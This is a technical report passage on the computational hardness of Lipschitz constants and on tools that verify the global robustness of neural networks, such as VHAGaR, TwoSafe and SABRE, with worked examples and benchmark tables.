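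For clauses with two literals, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates that number to within a factor below 22/21 unless P = NP. This limit also applies to the Lipschitz problem, which is therefore APX-hard, meaning that approximation is NP-hard below some fixed factor greater than 1. Froese and colleagues prove the stronger result that no approximation factor is achievable even with one input. The first layers of their network extract the k digits of the input one by one, and each digit selects a variable to set to true. So a small input dimension guarantees a polynomial-time algorithm only if the depth is also limited.

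### Input-convex networks

In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are nonnegative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Minimising such a function takes polynomial time, but whether its Lipschitz constant is also easy to compute depends on how distance is measured.

A network with one hidden layer and no biases shows why (worked here). Let

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂).

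Its gradient in each region is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on. The second coefficient is largest when exactly the units with a positive weight on x₂ are on, which happens at x = (0, 1). The gradient there is (1, 4). Checking both directions of each coordinate takes 2d such steps and gives a Lipschitz constant of 4 for L1 distance. For L∞ distance, the size of the gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so we try all 2ᵈ combinations of signs. The best is (+, +), which again gives the gradient (1, 4) and a constant of 5.

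Froese and colleagues generalise both methods to input-convex networks of any depth by solving one linear program for each direction. For Euclidean distance, no finite list of directions is enough, because the unit ball is round.

Several papers from August 2026 confirm this obstacle. In *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) prove W[1]-hardness for every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. They note that all the independent proofs place points exactly or approximately on a circle (or its Lᵖ counterpart). The corners of a polygon inscribed in the circle are all equally far from its centre, so each can represent one candidate vertex of a graph, while every other point of the polygon is closer to the centre. One of the independent proofs came from a pipeline of AI agents.

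| Distance between inputs | Size of the gradient | Input-convex networks | General networks with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest absolute coefficient | polynomial time | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in d |
| Lᵖ, for rational p with 1 < p < ∞ | Euclidean length for p = 2 | W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in d |
| L∞ | sum of absolute coefficients | 2ᵈ times a polynomial | NP-hard, W[1]-hard in d |

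*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) proves that the problem is also NP-complete in the Euclidean case, even if each hidden unit has at most nine nonzero weights. Approximation is easier than for general networks. For any fixed relative error, known algorithms approximate the constant of a one-hidden-layer input-convex network in fixed-parameter time. But the paper also proves that no deterministic algorithm can achieve every relative error in time bounded by a function of d times a polynomial in the input length and 1/error, unless W[1]-hard problems are fixed-parameter tractable.

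### Certifying inputs with a cheap upper bound

Safety guarantees need only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a crude one is easy to compute. Leino and colleagues developed a training method and a certifier that use such a bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, built a version of the certifier and verified its code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

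The bound comes from following two inputs through the layers. A weight matrix can stretch the Euclidean distance between them by at most a factor called its operator norm. ReLU never increases the distance. To compare classes j and k, only the difference between their two rows in the last matrix matters, and its Euclidean length bounds the final stretch. Multiplying these factors gives a number Lⱼₖ that bounds the Lipschitz constant of Nⱼ − Nₖ. The certifier computes these numbers once. It then certifies an input in class j if

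Nⱼ(x) − Nₖ(x) > ε·Lⱼₖ for every other class k.

This takes one comparison per competing class, with no search through activation patterns.

The method loses precision. For g, the first layer has the weights 1 and 1, with operator norm √2, and the last has −4 and 4, with length 4√2. The product is 8, twice the true constant, because the method does not account for the two units cancelling each other when both are on. With ε = 0.1, it certifies only inputs with confidence above 0.8, which are 60% of the domain, although 80% of the inputs are robust (worked here). A failed test therefore doesn't show that an input is vulnerable.

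The bound also gives δ* ≤ εL for the whole network, where L is the largest of the Lⱼₖ. Computing it takes polynomial time, which is consistent with the hardness of approximating δ* because the bound may exceed δ* by an arbitrarily large factor.

Leino and colleagues reduce the loss by training networks to have small bounds. Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images at a Euclidean distance of 0.3 for a network trained this way on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adversarial attacks showed that the true share was at most 1.72 percentage points higher. The method did less well on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, where the network classified only 57.7% of the images correctly, about 30 points below the most advanced networks trained for global robustness. Only 35.95% were both correct and certified at a distance of 0.141. The certifier supports only fully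 connected ReLU networks without biases.

The computed bound must also never fall below the true value. The earlier certifier estimated operator norms by the power method, which approaches the true value from below and can therefore return a number that is too low. Its code also had bugs. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged but made the computed constants far too small. At a distance of 1.58, the certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

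Their own program uses Gram iteration, which approaches the operator norm from above. It replaces a matrix M by MᵀM several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes a further root to undo the repeated squaring. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose operator norm is 1, the estimate is 1.41 at the start and 1.04 after three rounds (calculated for this report). Because the estimate is never below the norm, stopping early gives a weaker certificate that is still valid.

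These certificates use Euclidean distance, and converting them to L∞ weakens them considerably. If each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image changes by ε, the Euclidean distance is 28ε. A certificate for Euclidean distance 0.3 therefore guarantees robustness only against changes of up to about 0.011 per pixel (calculated for this report).

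## How far do verifiers for global robustness get in practice?

In 2017, Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on two copies of a network to prove that a small change in the input never changes a score by much. This worked only for small networks, because two copies have twice as many ReLU constraints as one and the inputs range over the whole domain instead of a small neighbourhood. Newer tools handle larger networks, largely because they track how much the two copies differ at each hidden unit.

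### Tracking the difference between the copies

Suppose we want to bound the difference between g(x) and g(x′) for ε = 0.1. The true maximum is 0.4. If we treat the copies separately, we know only that the first unit outputs between 0 and 3/4 and the second between 0 and 1/4. Based on these ranges alone, g(x) and g(x′) could each be anywhere from −2 to 2, so they could differ by as much as 4.

Comparing each unit with its twin in the other copy gives a much better bound. Twins have the same weights and bias, so z − z′ = x − x′ for both units of g, and |x − x′| is at most 0.1. ReLU never increases a difference, so the outputs of twins also differ by at most 0.1. With output weights of −4 and 4, the scores differ by at most 0.8.

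Linear bounds are tighter still. Write D for z − z′, and suppose D lies between −r and r. The difference between the outputs of the twins then lies between (D − r)/2 and (D + r)/2. Both units of g have the same D, which cancels when we combine them:

g(x) − g(x′) ≤ −4·(D − r)/2 + 4·(D + r)/2 = 4r = 0.4.

This is the exact value (worked here).

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* traces these linear bounds to a 2022 method by Wang, Huang and Zhu, which interleaves the two copies by linking each unit to its twin. RaVeN, a verifier from 2024, tightens the bounds by also using the ranges of the individual units. For example, if z and z′ are both negative, both outputs are 0, no matter how much z and z′ differ.

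Small differences also rule out many activation patterns. If z and z′ differ by at most 0.1, one twin can be on while the other is off only if both values are within 0.1 of zero.

### Units that a small patch cannot affect

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier VHAGaR searches for δ* with a mixed-integer program. A plain encoding of two copies of the network needs one 0/1 unknown for each hidden unit in each copy. VHAGaR shrinks the search by computing dependencies that follow from the perturbation or the network's computation. One of its test cases blackens a 3 by 3 square at the centre of an MNIST image, and this report uses a simple count to show how much such dependencies can save.

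Suppose the first layer is convolutional and applies the same nine weights to every 3 by 3 window of the 28 by 28 image, with one unit for each of the 26 × 26 = 676 windows. Only 5 × 5 = 25 of these windows overlap the black square. The other 651 units receive the same values in both copies, so each needs one unknown instead of two, and the total falls from 1,352 to 701. Blackening a single pixel instead affects only nine windows and leaves 685 unknowns.

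The affected area grows from layer to layer. After a second layer of the same kind, it covers 49 of 576 positions, and in a fully connected layer it usually covers every unit. Even within the affected area, some combinations of states may be impossible. Blackening can only lower pixel values, so if a first-layer unit has no negative weight on the nine pixels, its z cannot rise, and the unit cannot be off for the original image and on for the blackened one.

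An L∞ perturbation can change every pixel, so no twins are guaranteed to receive the same values. This leaves only the bound on their difference, which in the first layer is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

### VHAGaR's results

VHAGaR also speeds up the search with an adversarial attack. Ordinary attacks start from a given image, but here the image is unknown too, so Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen generalise them to unknown inputs. Each successful attack gives a lower bound on δ*, which lets the solver discard any part of the search space that cannot contain a larger value. The attack also gives the solver suggested values for some of the unknowns.

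VHAGaR was tested on fully connected and convolutional classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The main competitor was Marabou, a complete solver that, like Reluplex, uses a variant of the simplex algorithm. With a three-hour limit, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the minimal robust confidence averaged 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. VHAGaR was also 130.6 times faster than Marabou, and 78.6 times faster than its own mixed-integer program without the dependencies and attacks.

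These gaps are differences in confidence, so their size depends on the scale of each network's scores. A gap of 1.9 may be small for one network and large for another, but the comparison between the tools still holds.

In one experiment, the task was to find the confidence above which the 3 by 3 black square can no longer make a convolutional MNIST network mistake a 2 for a 3. VHAGaR found the exact bound within three hours. The plain program left a gap of 10.1, and Marabou left one of 86.6. Two sampling methods, which can only give lower bounds, returned about a third of the true value. A designer who used such a bound as the threshold would trust the network at confidence levels where the black square can still change its answer.

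### Two copies in an existing solver

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues extended Marabou itself, giving it two copies of the network and the piecewise linear approximation of softmax. They trained networks of up to 50 neurons on four datasets about people: German Credit (credit risk), Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending) and Law School (passing the bar exam).

For the German Credit network, the solver found violations at softmax thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for large perturbations. A binary search found the 0.75 threshold, to the nearest 0.05, in 45 seconds. The other three networks were robust at all confidence levels above 0.5, and each proof took at most 50 seconds.

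For Adult and Law School, this result may be due more to the networks than to the tool (worked here). Both datasets have two classes. If a two-class network passes at a threshold just above 0.5, every input within ε of a class boundary must have a confidence barely above 0.5. So either the class never changes as the continuous inputs vary, or the network is almost undecided throughout a band around each boundary, and neither is typical of a useful classifier.

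The same tool checks fairness, where the two inputs differ in a sensitive attribute. On the COMPAS dataset, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, it took 26 seconds to find a violation at a threshold of 0.99 and 171 minutes to prove that none exists at 0.999.

COMPAS has three classes, so the error of the softmax approximation matters. When Athavale and colleagues ran the real network on the violation, its confidence was only 0.969. The network is therefore unfair at confidence levels below 0.969 and fair at levels above 0.999, and the method leaves the levels in between undecided.

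### TwoSafe

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues replaced exact solving with approximation in a new tool, TwoSafe, which represents sets of inputs as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding multiples, between −1 and 1, of several fixed vectors called generators. Applying an affine map to a zonotope gives exactly another zonotope, but a ReLU unit that could be either on or off has to be approximated, which adds one generator for the error.

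TwoSafe passes three zonotopes through the network together: one for each copy and one for their difference. The starting sets must contain exactly the pairs within ε of each other. For one input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

with a, b and c between −1 and 1. The shared factor a moves both inputs together, while b and c separate them by up to 0.1. Neither input can leave the domain. This is another way to turn the diagonal band of pairs into a box. It needs three numbers per input coordinate instead of two, but no clipping units.

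If the approximation is too coarse, TwoSafe splits the problem in two by splitting the range of a generator's factor. Splitting a at 0 gives one subproblem with both inputs between 0 and 0.55, and another with both between 0.45 and 1. The overlap ensures that no pair is lost. Cutting the input range at 0.5 instead would miss the violating pair (0.45, 0.55), which has one input on each side.

A linear program then checks each pair of classes. TwoSafe replaces the softmax threshold κ with the margin ln(κ/(1 − κ)). Every input with softmax confidence above κ exceeds this margin, so a proof of robustness is also valid for the exact softmax. TwoSafe runs the network to confirm a violation before reporting it.

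The tests had a time limit of two hours and covered three larger networks. LHC classifies particles at CERN, ACAS Xu is one of the collision avoidance networks, and HAR recognises human activities from wearable sensors. The last two columns of the table give the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved robustness, out of those tested between 0.6 and 0.99.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Asymmetric definition | Symmetric definition |
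|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 16 | 2 layers of 40 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 layers of 50 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

A network's number of units is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. HAR is the largest of the three networks, but all its proofs succeeded without any splits, while ACAS Xu needed between 2,838 and 168,798 splits for the symmetric definition. HAR may have been easier because it was trained with L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and has made other verification problems easier.

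At ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe ran out of memory when checking the HAR network against the asymmetric definition, but it found a violation of the symmetric one. Every symmetric violation is also an asymmetric violation, so the network fails both definitions.

The perturbations are small. HAR's inputs range from −1 to 1, so even ε = 0.01 is only 1/200 of the range. The ACAS Xu result is less global than the others, since three of the five inputs vary by 0.08 or less. TwoSafe's quick check also found no input that reaches the required confidence on ACAS Xu, so the property proved there may hold only because it applies to no inputs. The check did find such inputs on the other networks.

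Athavale and colleagues put the previous limit at 15 ReLU units, but this figure applies only to their own 2024 tool, and VHAGaR had already handled convolutional image classifiers. The 2024 paper mentions up to 50 neurons, a count that may include inputs and outputs. On the larger networks, the 2024 tool ran out of time or memory, or reported false violations.

### Splitting on the difference

Local verifiers often use branch and bound. They start with an approximation and, if it is too coarse, pick a hidden unit and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. SABRE, the tool presented in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, adapts this method to pairs by splitting on the sign of D, the difference between twins before ReLU.

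For the first unit of g, with r = 0.1 and D = 0, the linear bounds allow the outputs to differ by 0.05, although equal values of z must give equal outputs. Treating D ≥ 0 as a separate case removes this error, because the difference between the outputs then lies between 0 and D. In the paper's own example of a tiny network, splitting on one ordinary unit bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on the difference between twins raises the lower bound to −0.067.

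The sign of D does not determine whether either twin is on. If D = 0.1, the outputs can still differ by anything from 0 to 0.1. Some approximation therefore remains even after SABRE has split on every difference.

The experiments used 817 queries about whether one score can change by more than δ. SABRE first runs RaVeN and starts splitting only if RaVeN fails.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Questions | Time limit | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting |
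|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 min | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 min | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 min | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30 to 120 min | 10 | 23 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6,287 | 117 | 30 to 120 min | 9 | 33 |

Altogether SABRE solved 319 questions, or 39%, compared with 14% for RaVeN alone. SABRE chooses where to split by estimating which split will tighten the bounds most. On GTSRB, splitting this way added 33 solved questions, while splitting at random added only 9.

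Whether splitting on differences works better than splitting on ordinary units depends on the network and on ε. On ACAS Xu, SABRE, which splits on differences, added 67 solved questions, compared with 12 and 9 for two methods that split on ordinary units. On CIFAR-10, those two methods added 28 and 31, and SABRE added 23. They did best at ε = 1/256, where they solved 16 questions each and SABRE solved 5. At ε = 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and they solved 4 each. Splitting on the difference helps little when the copies barely differ, and the CIFAR-10 network has an unusually large number of units that could be either on or off.

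Each image question is global only within a box around one given image. It covers all close pairs in that box, where a pixel can move by at most 12/256, about 5% of its range. The result for 9,518 neurons therefore doesn't mean that SABRE can check a network of that size over all possible images.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

The hardness results apply to complete verifiers, which always reach the correct yes-or-no answer if they run long enough. Marabou is complete, and VHAGaR's mixed-integer program also finds the exact bound, up to rounding, given enough time.

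RaVeN, SABRE and TwoSafe are sound but incomplete, meaning that any robustness proof they produce is valid, but they may fail to find one. Allowing incompleteness lets a verifier be fast on every network. For g, computing the simple bound of 0.8 takes a few additions, and this bound proves that the scores change by at most 1. The scores also change by at most 0.5, but a verifier that uses only this bound has to return "unknown" for δ = 0.5. If P ≠ NP, every sound polynomial-time verifier must fail to prove robustness for some robust networks. The certificates based on Lipschitz bounds are incomplete for the same reason.

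In practice, a time limit makes the distinction less clear, because a complete verifier that runs out of time also gives no answer. TwoSafe and SABRE may keep splitting until they run out of time. VHAGaR still gives an answer for every confidence level outside the gap between its two bounds.

### Comparing the sizes

According to Athavale and colleagues, verifiers for local robustness scale to networks with thousands of neurons. They chose ACAS Xu as the most complex fully connected network in VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Reluplex verified properties of single runs on the ACAS Xu networks in 2017. Nine years later, TwoSafe needed almost two hours to prove one of these networks robust for pairs of runs at a threshold of 0.7, and only in a small part of the input space.

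The results of the global tools do not rank them, because the tools check different conditions on different sets of inputs.

| Tool | Condition on close pairs | Inputs covered | Networks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHAGaR | asymmetric, with the margin as confidence | all images | classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 | limit of 3 hours |
| Marabou with two copies (2024) | asymmetric, with softmax confidence | whole domain | up to 50 neurons | longest fairness proof 171 minutes |
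| TwoSafe | asymmetric or symmetric, with softmax confidence | whole domain, except for ACAS Xu | up to 500 ReLU units | limit of 2 hours |
| SABRE | bounded change in one score | operating ranges or boxes around an image | up to 9,518 neurons | limits of 7 minutes to 2 hours |

Comparing tools directly can be misleading when they use different definitions of global robustness. For example, with ε = 0.1 and a margin of 0.3, the network g satisfies the symmetric definition but not the asymmetric one. A tool that proves the first is no better than one that refutes the second, since both are correct. A fair comparison would need the same networks, inputs and definition for every tool, but Athavale and colleagues note that there is no standard set of benchmarks for global robustness yet.
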